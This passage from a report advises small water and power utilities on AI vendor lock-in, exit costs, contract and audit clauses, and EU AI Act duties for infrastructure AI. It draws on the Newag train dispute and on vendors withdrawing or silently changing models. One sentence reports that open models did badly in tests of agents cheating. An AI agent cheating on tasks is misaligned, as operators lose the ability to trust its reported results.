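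As staff rely on AI, they lose manual skill, which also weakens the utility's bargaining position with the vendor. The three staff can stop using the adviser at any time as long as they can still set doses from a table and a jar test. Five years later, the most senior may have retired, and the other two may never have set a dose during a storm without the adviser.

AI built into other equipment is even harder to give up. The "pump health" alarm cost the utility nothing, but the utility would have to replace its whole SCADA system to stop depending on the alarm's vendor.

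### What leaving would cost

The cost of leaving a vendor is the cost of recovering the data, connecting a replacement, testing it and getting it approved, retraining staff, and running the plant by hand in the meantime. All the figures below are illustrative.

The example utility spends $40,000 a year on alum. The adviser saves 15% of that, or $6,000, and about 150 hours of staff time, worth another $6,000 at $40 an hour. The subscription costs $5,000, so the utility's net saving is $7,000 a year.

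| Item | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data recovery | Vendor's export fee ($1,000); 20 hours of the integrator's time at $150 | $4,000 |
| New integration | 60 hours of the integrator's time | $9,000 |
| Testing and approval | 75 hours of staff time ($3,000); an engineer's report for the regulator ($4,000) | $7,000 |
| Retraining | 25 hours for each of three staff | $3,000 |
| Six months of manual dosing | Lost savings on alum and staff time ($6,000), less the subscription ($2,500) | $3,500 |
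| **Total** | | **$26,500** |

The total is nearly four years of net savings. If a rival product had the same price and benefits but not the fault, switching would pay for itself over five years only if the fault cost the utility more than $5,300 a year. Even if the vendor doubled the subscription, the extra $5,000 a year would come to $25,000 over five years, and the utility would still do slightly better by staying.

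The utility could also go back to dosing by hand permanently. It would avoid the new integration, the testing and most of the retraining, but it would give up the $7,000 a year. That figure roughly limits the losses the vendor can impose, since a fault or price rise that costs more would make the adviser worse than having none. The limit holds only as long as somebody at the plant can still dose by hand.

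This arithmetic applies only to faults that waste money. If the adviser starts letting cloudy water through the filters, the utility has to stop using the adviser that day, whatever the cost. A utility with no affordable alternative may be slower to conclude that the adviser has such a fault.

### The Newag trains

A dispute over Polish trains is the best-documented example of a customer unable to run equipment it owned, though it involves conventional software, not AI. Newag, a Polish manufacturer, sold its Impuls trains to several regional railways. One of them, Koleje Dolnośląskie, used an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), for maintenance. In 2022, trains that SPS had serviced would not start, and Newag said SPS's technicians had broken something.

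More than half of the trains were soon out of service, according to RailTarget, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes what they found. The earliest version of the lock seems to have disabled a train after it stood still for ten days. Two trains that had never been to SPS also locked up while waiting for a place there, which made it hard to believe that careless technicians were to blame. Newag got those two running again without explaining how. When the researchers examined them afterwards, the limit had gone up to 21 days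 and the software also checked whether the train was near a known workshop. In one batch this check went wrong, and trains full of passengers shut down as they passed through Mińsk Mazowiecki station.

Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes another train that locks itself every year on 21 November and 21 December. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. The researchers freed other trains by changing stored settings, but this one would have needed a change to the program itself. Safety rules require a new certificate before a train with a changed program may legally run, so the researchers left the lock in place.

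Newag denies writing any such code. It told Woźniak that its source code contains no locking function, and it has suggested that competitors tampered with the trains. Newag (2025) blames the anomalies on unauthorised interference with the control systems and says that this interference endangers passengers. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that the company also demanded that railways take the unlocked trains out of service.

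Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. Newag states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software, which makes it hard to argue that they planted the lock. None of this proves who wrote the lock, but Newag has offered no convincing account of how code aimed at rival workshops got into the trains of several railways.

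Newag sued SPS and three of the researchers. The copyright case opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the ruling does not apply because the researchers changed only a setting and so corrected no error. Woźniak answers that nobody could have known which setting to change without reading the program.

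iFixit, which campaigns for the right to repair, reported that by July 2025 Newag was claiming 6.45 million złoty ($1.7 million) in Warsaw and 5.1 million ($1.36 million) in a second suit in Gdańsk. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that Polish antitrust and law enforcement authorities had taken up the case against Newag. The company's annual accounts, Newag (2026), cover only land disputes under the heading of court cases, but this does not show that the suits over the trains have ended.

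Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, told iFixit that Newag used to charge about €25,000 to unlock a train. When three more trains locked up in June 2025, Newag at first refused to unlock them, then relented. Public customers still buy from Newag. In January 2026, the Małopolska region and its railway ordered seven more trains for 311 million złoty, including maintenance. Buying maintenance with the trains at least settles its price while the buyer can still choose another manufacturer.

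The railway and its workshop got their answer because outsiders could read the program. A small operator could not count on outsiders being able to read a learned model. It might also struggle to find an expert willing to try, now that three people who examined the railway's program have had to defend themselves in court.

### When the vendor leaves first

A vendor can also end the relationship, and the customer then pays most of the cost of leaving at a time it did not choose. In June 2025, Windsurf, which sold an AI programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Its chief executive said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. If the example utility's vendor rents its model, the utility could lose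 its adviser in the same way, because of a dispute between two companies it has never dealt with.

Sometimes the product keeps running but the model behind it changes, as when Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. This avoids an outage, but the operator is then running a model it has not tested, perhaps without knowing it.

Vendors of energy equipment can have more direct control. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and many inverters stay connected to their manufacturer over the internet. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that owners were not allowed to use them there. The incident was linked to a dispute over sales territories between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own name. It is unclear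 how many inverters stopped. The concern for a small electric co-op is that a similar dispute could switch off customers' equipment on its lines.

### What a small buyer can obtain

Thapa and colleagues found that existing frameworks give infrastructure operators limited guidance on handling models that a vendor controls. For a utility with three employees, some of the usual remedies are much more realistic than others.

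Exportable data is the easiest to get. The staff can ask for a monthly export in a format that a spreadsheet can open, and then open it to check that it is readable. Even if the vendor refuses, the utility can still keep its own copy of the most valuable data, which is the river readings from its SCADA system and the results of its own jar tests.

Open interfaces are connections that follow a published standard, so products from different companies can use them. A small customer cannot make a vendor redesign its product, but it can prefer a product that already has open interfaces, and it can ask the integrator to document any connection it builds. Suppose these two remedies cut data recovery from $4,000 to $500 and new integration from $9,000 to $3,000. The cost of leaving would fall to $17,000, and switching would be worthwhile over five years if a fault cost at least $3,400 a year, instead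 of $5,300.

Local operation means that the adviser runs on a computer at the plant without the vendor's cloud. A small predictive model should run on the control room's desktop, so a utility can reasonably ask for this with a dosing adviser. Local operation protects the utility from a sudden cut-off only if the software does not also need to check its licence online. The staff can test this by disconnecting the computer from the internet for a week. Running the adviser locally also means that the staff have to handle backups and install updates themselves.

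Some buyers arrange for a third party to hold the vendor's source code and release it if the vendor goes out of business. The three staff could not use the code themselves, so the arrangement would help only if another company were willing to take over the product and the deposit also included the trained model and instructions for running it. A utility this size is unlikely to get such an agreement alone, though a vendor might accept one if many of its customers asked together.

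Woźniak goes further, arguing that software in publicly funded equipment should be free for anyone to use and change, or that buyers should at least receive the source code, full documentation and a licence that lets their contractors modify it. Some buyers already ask for part of this. A 2026 tender for overhauling Polish rail vehicles requires the contractor to hand over administrator credentials, down to the firmware, so that the buyer can do its own repairs. An exit clause that obliges the vendor to help with the handover is a more modest request and probably more realistic for a small utility.

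### Running a model without the vendor

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can stop supporting it but cannot take back downloaded copies. Using such a model for the assistant that reads alarm logs would remove the risk of a sudden withdrawal. It would also prevent silent updates to the model, provided the utility or someone it trusts holds the copy. Renting an open model from a hosting company gives no such protection, since most of the suspected silent changes in hosted models were in open ones.

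Running a model probably takes more expertise than a small operator has. Someone has to maintain the computer, install security patches, control who can log in and decide when to move to a newer model. CISA notes that an organisation which builds its own AI has complete control over the design, but a utility that cannot maintain a system has no useful control over it. Open models also did badly in Gray Swan's tests of cheating by agents. The example utility would probably be worse off running its own language model than renting one.

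An integrator could host one open model for twenty utilities, or an association could do it for its members, as Dairyland Power Cooperative does with the assistant it built. The operators would still depend on the host, and if the host is the integrator, they would rely even more on a company that already maintains their controls. But this dependence is easier to end. If the host raises its prices or does poor work, another host can load the same model, and the utilities can use the reference set to confirm that the answers are as good. The utilities would also have to insist on keeping copies of the host's instructions and settings.

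This reply is convincing for a general assistant but less so for the dosing adviser, because an open language model cannot replace a model trained to dose alum. If the adviser takes only three readings, the utility's staff can run it on the 1,000 combinations described earlier and save the recommended doses as a table, provided the licence allows it. Staff could still use the table if the vendor disappeared, though it would not adapt to changes in the river.

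Such a table helps only if the staff remember how to dose from it. They could keep in practice by turning the adviser off one day a month, including some stormy days, when the skill matters most. At the savings assumed above, those twelve days would cost the utility about $400 a year.

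## Contract terms and audit rights

The example utility has the most influence over a vendor just before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract can secure things that are hard to get later, such as the name of the model or notice before the model changes. But a clause has no effect unless someone at the utility uses it, and a vendor that prefers to say little can often comply with the wording without telling staff anything useful.

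### What to ask for and how vendors can sidestep it

CISA advises operators to demand contracts from operational technology vendors that, besides requiring the component lists and fault notices described earlier, explicitly describe a product's AI features, limit what the vendor does with plant data, and specify when AI features can be turned off, "with control given to the operator". For cloud services, CISA adds clauses on incident response and audit. The vendor list does not cover liability or exit, so the table below adds both. The table's examples of empty compliance are illustrative.

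| Clause | What the utility must do to benefit | How a vendor can comply and reveal little |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI features and model supplier | Look up the model and add each feature to the inventory | State that the product "may use third-party AI" |
| Notice and refusal of updates | Rerun the reference set before the notice period ends | Announce "performance improvements" |
| Access to logs | Save the logs and compare them with jar tests | Provide the doses without the readings behind them |
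| Notice of known faults | Name someone to read the notices and act on them | Post them on a web page that nobody at the plant visits |
| Limits on use of plant data | Decide which readings may leave the plant | Promise not to reuse "customer data", defined to exclude sensor readings |
| Switch to disable AI features | Turn the AI off and run the plant without it | Hide the AI's output while the AI keeps running |
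| Audit | Find an auditor and pay for the work | Send a security certificate for its head office |
| Liability | Prove that the AI caused the loss | Accept liability up to a few thousand dollars |
| Exit | Test an export while the contract is still running | Return the data in a format that only its own software opens |

Disclosure matters most in contracts that don't appear to be about AI. According to Water Online's *AI Governance Policy Starter Template For Water And Wastewater Utilities*, prepared by Trinnex, most of a utility's AI exposure comes from features inside other products, including SCADA add-ons. The example utility would therefore want the disclosure clause in its SCADA maintenance agreement and its integrator contract, and the clause should cover AI that either company adds later. The utility can take its questions from GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a form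 for vendors that sell to governments, which covers data use, who can activate AI features and how the vendor manages its models. Snow's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities* (2026) also advises utilities to record who is accountable for each use of AI.

Notice of an update is useful only if it arrives before the update. The contract terms in the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) require vendors to revise their fact sheets within 30 days of any substantive change, so a vendor could change the model on 1 March and report it on 30 March. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, proposed requiring vendors to give notice before material changes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government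 Use of AI*. A buyer can also ask for version pinning, which lets users stay on the current model. Sacramento County uses its *AI FactSheet* to ask vendors whether they allow this.

The wording of a fault clause affects how early the utility hears about a problem. CISA's version covers any "indication" of improper advice, a much lower threshold than the confirmed defects a vendor's lawyers would probably prefer. If three other plants complain that the dosing adviser recommends too little alum in storms, the vendor has an indication of a problem long before it has confirmed a defect.

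Plant data is a harder case because the utility has reasons both to share it and to withhold it. CISA warns that readings a vendor uses for training may persist in the model and reveal how a plant operates. GSA's proposed terms would ban vendors from using government data to train or improve any AI model unless the contract allows it. A total ban would hurt the example utility, since the vendor needs the plant's recent readings to retrain the adviser when the river changes. The utility could allow training of its own adviser and require permission for any other use.

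Staff need an off switch they can operate without the vendor. The DC terms require the vendor to stop using an AI system immediately when the contracting officer requests it, but a request is little help if nobody at the vendor answers at two in the morning. Staff also need to know what else the switch turns off, for example whether the ordinary low-pressure alarm still works after they disable "pump health".

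The DC terms also require the vendor to "delete or return" the District's data when the contract ends. Because of the "or", a vendor could comply by deleting four years of river readings without returning them. The example utility would want the vendor to return a readable copy before deleting the data.

### Taking the audit right apart

An audit right is a contractual right to inspect a vendor's records, systems or tests. Contracts often state it in one sentence, but its value depends on who may inspect, what they may see and when, who pays, and what happens if they find a fault. The DC terms cover some of these points better than others.

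The DC clause lets the District audit the vendor and any relevant subcontractors. Including subcontractors matters if the vendor rents its model, because the utility has no contract with the model's owner. But the vendor can only pass on rights that the owner has given it, and a small software company may struggle to get them from a large AI developer. The clause does not mention outside auditors. A utility with three employees will almost never do an audit itself, so it should add the words "or a representative it appoints".

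The District may inspect work processes, services and documents to confirm that the vendor is complying with the contract. If the contract sets no standard for accuracy, an adviser could pass that audit while recommending poor doses. The DC terms require the system to be "suitable for its intended use", but engineers could disagree about what that means. The example utility could define it with a number, for instance by requiring the adviser's dose to be within 10% of the jar test result in at least nine out of ten weekly tests.

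The clause sets no limit on how often the District may audit. A vendor with hundreds of customers may want to limit audits to one a year, with a month's notice. That might be acceptable for routine checks, but the utility would need an exception for the days after an incident, before the logs are overwritten.

The vendor must provide access to information and personnel at no extra charge, although the District still has to pay its own auditor. Under a separate clause, if the District decides that the vendor has not promptly resolved an incident, it can give the vendor ten calendar days to fix the system. The vendor must then show that the system is ready for use again or concede that it is unsuitable. Without such a clause, a utility could pay for an expensive audit and still be left with a faulty system.

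### A right to inspect without an inspector

Even if the vendor granted all of this, the three staff could not tell from visiting its office and reading its procedures whether it had tested the model properly. If an independent specialist needed 60 hours at $200 an hour, the audit would cost $12,000, which is more than twice the adviser's $5,000 annual subscription and more than the $7,000 a year that the adviser saves. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.) A sensible manager would not pay for that every year.

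An unused audit right might still make a vendor keep better records, but only if the vendor thinks someone may use it. The right could also become useful after a serious incident, when an insurer or regulator might be willing to pay for an investigation. Most small operators, though, can realistically only share an audit with other customers or rely on work the vendor has already commissioned. CISA accepts the second option for security, advising operators to conduct regular audits or "obtain proof" that the vendor does.

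| | Who sets the scope | What the example utility would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own audit | The utility | Answers to its own questions | Cost, and nobody on staff to judge the result |
| Pooled audit | The customers taking part | Answers to questions they share | Little about this particular river |
| Third-party report from the vendor | Mostly the vendor | An outside auditor's findings on the vendor's controls | May leave out the adviser or the rented model |
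| Certification | The standard, applied to the parts of the business the vendor chooses | That the vendor met the standard when the certifier checked | Nothing about whether doses are right |

The best-known third-party report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines how a service company protects its systems and data. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Either can show that a vendor has orderly procedures, and a vendor that lacks them may be a poor choice. But a vendor with excellent procedures can still sell an AI adviser that was never trained or tested on data from a muddy river.

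Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found that public agencies often treat SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough sign of good practice when they buy AI. There are no comparable certificates for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular setting, so agencies have to rely on what the vendor tells them about both.

### What EU law requires of banks' contracts

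The most developed audit rules come from finance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lists what banks, insurers and other financial firms must put in their contracts with technology providers. It does not cover water utilities, but it shows what a strong contract looks like and how much work it takes to use one.

The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires every such contract to say where the provider processes data and how the customer gets its data back, in an easily accessible format, if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends. The provider must also help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price fixed beforehand. A small utility could copy that last term, because it would have no leverage to negotiate hourly rates after an incident.

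Stricter terms apply when the service supports a critical or important function. The contract must then set precise performance targets and require the provider to report developments that could affect its service. The customer, an auditor it appoints and the regulator all get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other agreement may limit these rights in practice. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. On exit, the provider must keep the service running through a transition period long enough for the customer to switch providers or bring the work in-house.

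A supplementary standard, the European Union's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, covers how firms should use these rights. They can audit alone, join a pooled audit, or, where appropriate, use certificates and the provider's own audit reports. They may not rely solely on these documents over time, and must meet eight conditions before using them. For example, a firm must be satisfied with the auditor's competence and have the right to request a wider scope.

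The example utility could not meet all eight, but some of them are useful for checking a vendor's report. Staff can check how old the report is, who wrote it and whether it names the product they bought. They can also check whether the auditor tested the controls in operation or only read the vendor's policies. These checks take about half an hour and would expose the certificate that covers only the vendor's head office.

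DORA lets a microenterprise, its term for a very small firm, agree to delegate its audit rights to an independent auditor appointed by the provider. The firm can then ask that auditor for information at any time. This gives it access to a specialist who has seen the system and has to answer its questions, although an auditor who wants more work from the provider has a reason to be lenient. For a utility with three employees, this arrangement may still be more useful than a full audit right that it never uses.

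### Pooled audits in practice

In a pooled audit, several customers of one vendor hire a single auditor and share the results. If 20 utilities split the $12,000 audit above, each would pay $600. The vendor also benefits, since it answers one set of questions instead of 20.

EIOPA's *DORA 252*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, confirms that pooled audits can satisfy DORA. Each firm's management must still approve the auditor, scope, method and frequency, and each firm must keep the right to conduct its own audit. These conditions prevent a bank from using a weak shared audit as an excuse. But a small utility would probably approve whatever the group proposed, because it would have no one who could object on technical grounds.

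*DORA* (2026), published by the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, describes how several financial institutions jointly audited LuxTrust, a company whose services much of the sector uses. A lead bank organised the tender and combined the institutions' requirements, and the consultancy Wavestone carried out the audit. The association reports lower costs and deeper coverage, but it gives no figures and does not reveal what the auditors found. Everyone it quotes either took part or works for the association. The example shows that competing firms can organise a joint audit and that a provider will cooperate, but not that the audit uncovered anything a certificate would have missed.

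Luxembourg's banks were also unusually well placed, because they shared a provider, LuxTrust, had a legal duty to oversee it and employed staff who understood audits. The firms behind the question to EIOPA were in an even stronger position, because they were the sole owners of the provider they wanted to audit. Small water utilities have none of these advantages unless an association or a state agency organises them.

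### Public templates

A small operator can get good contract wording free. The best-known American source is the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that the city of San José founded in November 2023. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors had hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, and staff elsewhere reported the same problem. The coalition reported more than 850 member agencies by August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Its templates include a vendor agreement, which sets requirements for AI systems, and an AI FactSheet with 23 questions for vendors. The coalition's approach suits a small utility because one employee can fill several roles and the agency's "AI Expert" isn't expected to be an expert at the start.

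The FactSheet also provides the best evidence of what vendors disclose when a buyer asks. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Vendors explained well what their products were for, but 22 of the 39 FactSheets contained little or no relevant information about training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

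Vendors gave several reasons for not disclosing more. Competitors could read their answers, because the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets and public-records laws could expose anything a vendor writes to a government. One vendor said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge the answers.

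Vendors might share some of this information in conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet works better as the start of a discussion than as an evaluation, and one agency employee said a vendor had answered openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The example utility is a public body too, so a vendor might prefer to show it test results on a video call rather than send them. In that case, the staff should write down what they saw.

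The DC terms require the vendor to attest that its completed FactSheet accurately represents the system. This gives the answers some legal force, because claims made to win the sale become promises in the contract. It works well for specific claims, but a vendor that writes "high accuracy" has promised almost nothing, so the operator should ask for a number before attaching the FactSheet.

European public buyers can use the EU model clauses for AI, which come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that the latest version, from March 2025, is non-binding and follows the EU's AI Act. European Commission (2023) explained with the first version that the clauses are meant to accompany a contract that already covers matters such as payment, acceptance and liability.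 A utility that used the clauses alone would have no agreed remedy for its losses.

*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, by the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, also argues that the clauses set no substantive limits on how anyone develops or uses AI, so the buyer has to find those elsewhere. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* warns that even the light version may be more than many purchases need. Both criticisms are fair for a small operator, which would have to read a long document written for larger buyers and still work out for itself what counts as a good enough dose.

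### Liability and what vendors accept

Few public figures show which liability and warranty terms AI vendors accept. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* points buyers to research by World Commerce and Contracting, a trade association, on the terms that parties negotiate and dispute most. But how often parties negotiate or dispute a term does not show which side prevailed.

Vendors commonly cap their liability. In its legal advice, the National Law Review describes "supercaps", higher limits for particular harms such as data breaches, as a middle ground between the ordinary cap and unlimited liability. It also argues that a vendor's duty to cover third-party claims should not count towards the cap.

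Suppose the example vendor caps its liability at one year's fees, which are $5,000. If a bad dose leads to a boil-water notice and the utility spends $60,000 on overtime, flushing pipes and extra tests, it could recover at most $5,000. A supercap of five times the fees would raise this to $25,000. Under either cap, the utility would have to prove that the adviser was at fault, and the vendor could reply that the utility's staff entered the dose. Without a log of the recommendation and a jar test from that day, the claim would probably fail.

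The DC terms are at the end of the range that most favors the customer. The vendor must cover third parties' claims even if the District's own negligence contributed to them. That would help if a customer fell ill and sued, but it would not pay for the overtime and the flushing, which are not third-party claims. A vendor earning $5,000 a year from a small utility is very unlikely to accept such a term.

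Even the federal government meets resistance when it proposes contract terms for AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, warned that GSA's proposed AI clause was too broad and could have "a chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. Its members' concerns included disclosure and responsibility for other companies' services, two of the areas where a small operator most needs help. Contractors have an interest in lighter terms and may eventually accept some of what they object to now. But if they push back against one of the world's largest buyers, a utility with 4,000 customers should not expect to rewrite a vendor's contract alone.

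### Can small buyers change the terms?

The argument that a small operator can only accept a vendor's standard terms or not buy is mainly economic. The legal costs of negotiating one small contract could use up the vendor's first-year profit from it, so losing the sale would be cheaper. The vendor would also find it hard to keep track of different terms for every customer. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers of off-the-shelf products to compare the vendor's standard licence with their needs, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

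A contract that may not be worth negotiating for one small utility can be worth negotiating for several buyers together, and other small utilities can then join it. GovAI Coalition members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* lets agencies search for contracts to copy or "piggyback" on, which means buying under terms another agency has already agreed. The example utility would still have to check that it is eligible and that the contract covers its product. Much of the coalition's material concerns office tools such as chatbots and translation, so a contract for a dosing adviser may be hard to find.

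Outside requirements can be even more effective. DORA requires every bank to secure audit rights, so a provider that refuses them loses the whole sector. A state drinking-water regulator could have a similar effect by approving AI dosing only if the contract includes an off switch and access to logs. A lender that finances treatment plants or an insurer that covers them could set the same condition. DORA is evidence that a regulator can do this. For lenders and insurers, the idea is plausible but untested, and they would have to care enough about AI to write the condition and check that it is met.

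Joint terms strict enough for a large city might drive away the small vendors that know water treatment best, and a vendor may raise its price to cover the extra work. These risks are a reason to keep the list of joint terms short.

### Clauses worth insisting on

The example utility has limited influence, so it should push for clauses that its own staff can use without a lawyer or an auditor. Four clauses meet that test, and none should burden a willing vendor much.

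The most important contract term gives staff a switch to turn the AI off and commits the vendor to keeping the rest of the equipment working when the AI is off. The switch protects the plant even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, and staff can test it in an afternoon. If the AI changes settings itself, the utility should reject any vendor that refuses this term.

The next term is thirty days' written notice of any change that could alter the AI's output, including changes to its instructions and settings, with a right to return to the previous version. If the vendor cannot keep an old version for one customer, the utility can instead accept being among the later customers to receive a staged release.

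The utility also needs its own copy of the logs and plant data, with the readings, recommendation, time and model version in each entry. It can use these records to compare the recommendations with jar tests, support a claim for damages or move to another vendor. A monthly export is safer than a promise to hand everything over when the contract ends, since a bankrupt vendor may not keep that promise.

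The fourth term requires the vendor to tell a named person at the utility about any sign that the AI gives bad advice, and to identify the model and the company that runs it. Staff need this notice because tests at their own plant cannot show what has happened at others. If the fault could affect water quality, the vendor should phone as well as email, because an email sent on Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

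A general audit right is worth including if the vendor agrees to it easily and it covers audits by a representative and audits shared with other customers. Holding the right requires no spending, and an association might one day use it. A higher liability cap is worth requesting once. If the vendor refuses, the utility would do better to work on a limit on the alum pump, which works even if no one can prove who caused a bad dose.

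## How the law divides duties between operator and vendor

A small utility can rarely change a vendor's contract, but a law can impose the same terms on every vendor. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to doing this for infrastructure. It assigns separate duties to the vendor (the "provider") and the operator (the "deployer"). The main duties for infrastructure AI start in December 2027, but under the European Commission's reading of the Act, they will probably not apply to most small operators. US law has much less on AI and places nearly all the responsibility on the operator.

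### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to AI it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, this means safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only handles non-safety tasks such as optimisation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

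The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, and the Commission's help page for the Act repeats many of them. The table applies them to the example utility as if it were in the EU.

| AI at the plant | Closest official example | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor that uses AI (if the utility bought one) | The same device | Yes |
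| "Pump health" alarm | Maintenance prediction for a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | Probably not, if ordinary alarms would catch a failure |
| Dosing adviser, with staff entering the dose | Tools that optimise cost or efficiency | Probably not |
| Dosing adviser that sets the alum pump itself | AI that adjusts traffic lights | Unclear, but more likely |
| Assistant that explains alarm logs | Tools that only provide information | No |

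The dosing adviser is the hardest to classify. Its vendor sells it to save alum, which is optimisation, but too low a dose in a storm could let cloudy water through the filters. The vendor could answer that the turbidity alarm would prevent the harm, and the guidelines do tell assessors to consider backup systems. The Act's recital 55, an explanatory passage that Austria's regulator RTR quotes, complicates the question further by describing safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, that could exclude a dosing AI that the plant cannot run without, which would be an odd result.

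Some of the official examples are also difficult to reconcile. On the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is in scope if its output supports decisions about load or shutdown, but out of scope if its output is for a person to check. A vendor could describe many products either way.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared two months before the new definition became law. They are only a draft, and they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

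### Why most small operators fall outside

According to the European Commission, even a clear safety component is high-risk only if the operator using it is one that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same AI falls outside the high-risk rules if an operator without that status uses it.

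Size matters, though it is not a formal test. The European Commission's *Linee guida Commissione UE 11 settembre 2025 Direttiva CER* (2025) encourage member states to consider how large and how likely a disruption would be, and to give particular weight to effects on other sectors. A waterworks with 4,000 customers would therefore seem an unlikely choice unless it supplied something like a regional hospital or a power station.

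### What the vendor and the operator would owe

According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the vendor of a high-risk system must document it, make it robust, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The vendor must also design the system so that people can oversee it, including, where relevant, with built-in limits that the AI cannot override.

The most useful duty for a buyer is in Article 13 of the Act, which requires the vendor to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the known circumstances that could create risks, the maintenance the system needs (including software updates) and how to collect its logs. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data. American public agencies ask for much of this in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets but often get no performance results.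 In Europe, a critical entity will have a legal right to those results.

Those instructions are only part of the technical documentation. The vendor keeps the full file for the authorities and has no general duty to show it to customers. For infrastructure AI, the vendor also does its own conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements, with no outside body involved. Correct paperwork is therefore not an independent finding that the AI works.

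Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. The operator must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the AI, make sure any input data it controls suits the AI's purpose, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk, it must stop using the AI and tell the vendor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, then the authorities. The vendor normally has up to 15 days to report such an incident, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

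If the example utility were a critical entity, its three staff could keep logs and call the vendor, but they would struggle to show that someone competent was overseeing the AI overnight. The Act does not lighten the Article 26 duties for an operator this small.

An operator can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. Under Article 25, an operator counts as the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A critical entity might do this by connecting an advisory dosing tool directly to the pump. Under the European Union's amendments, the original vendor must then provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Cautious vendors will probably put this restriction in every manual, so operators should check for it before they change what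 an AI is allowed to do.

The amended Article 25 is more helpful when a vendor rents its model from another company. If the vendor's system is high-risk, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The vendor would then find it harder to excuse an uninformative answer by saying that it knows little about the model.

### Dates and relief for small organisations

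The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure AI and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which includes some hospital AI.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of product, so a vendor that sells one AI controller in November 2027 could sell identical ones to private water companies in 2031 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may help some town waterworks. For other customers, the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining a model each year would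 count as a significant change.

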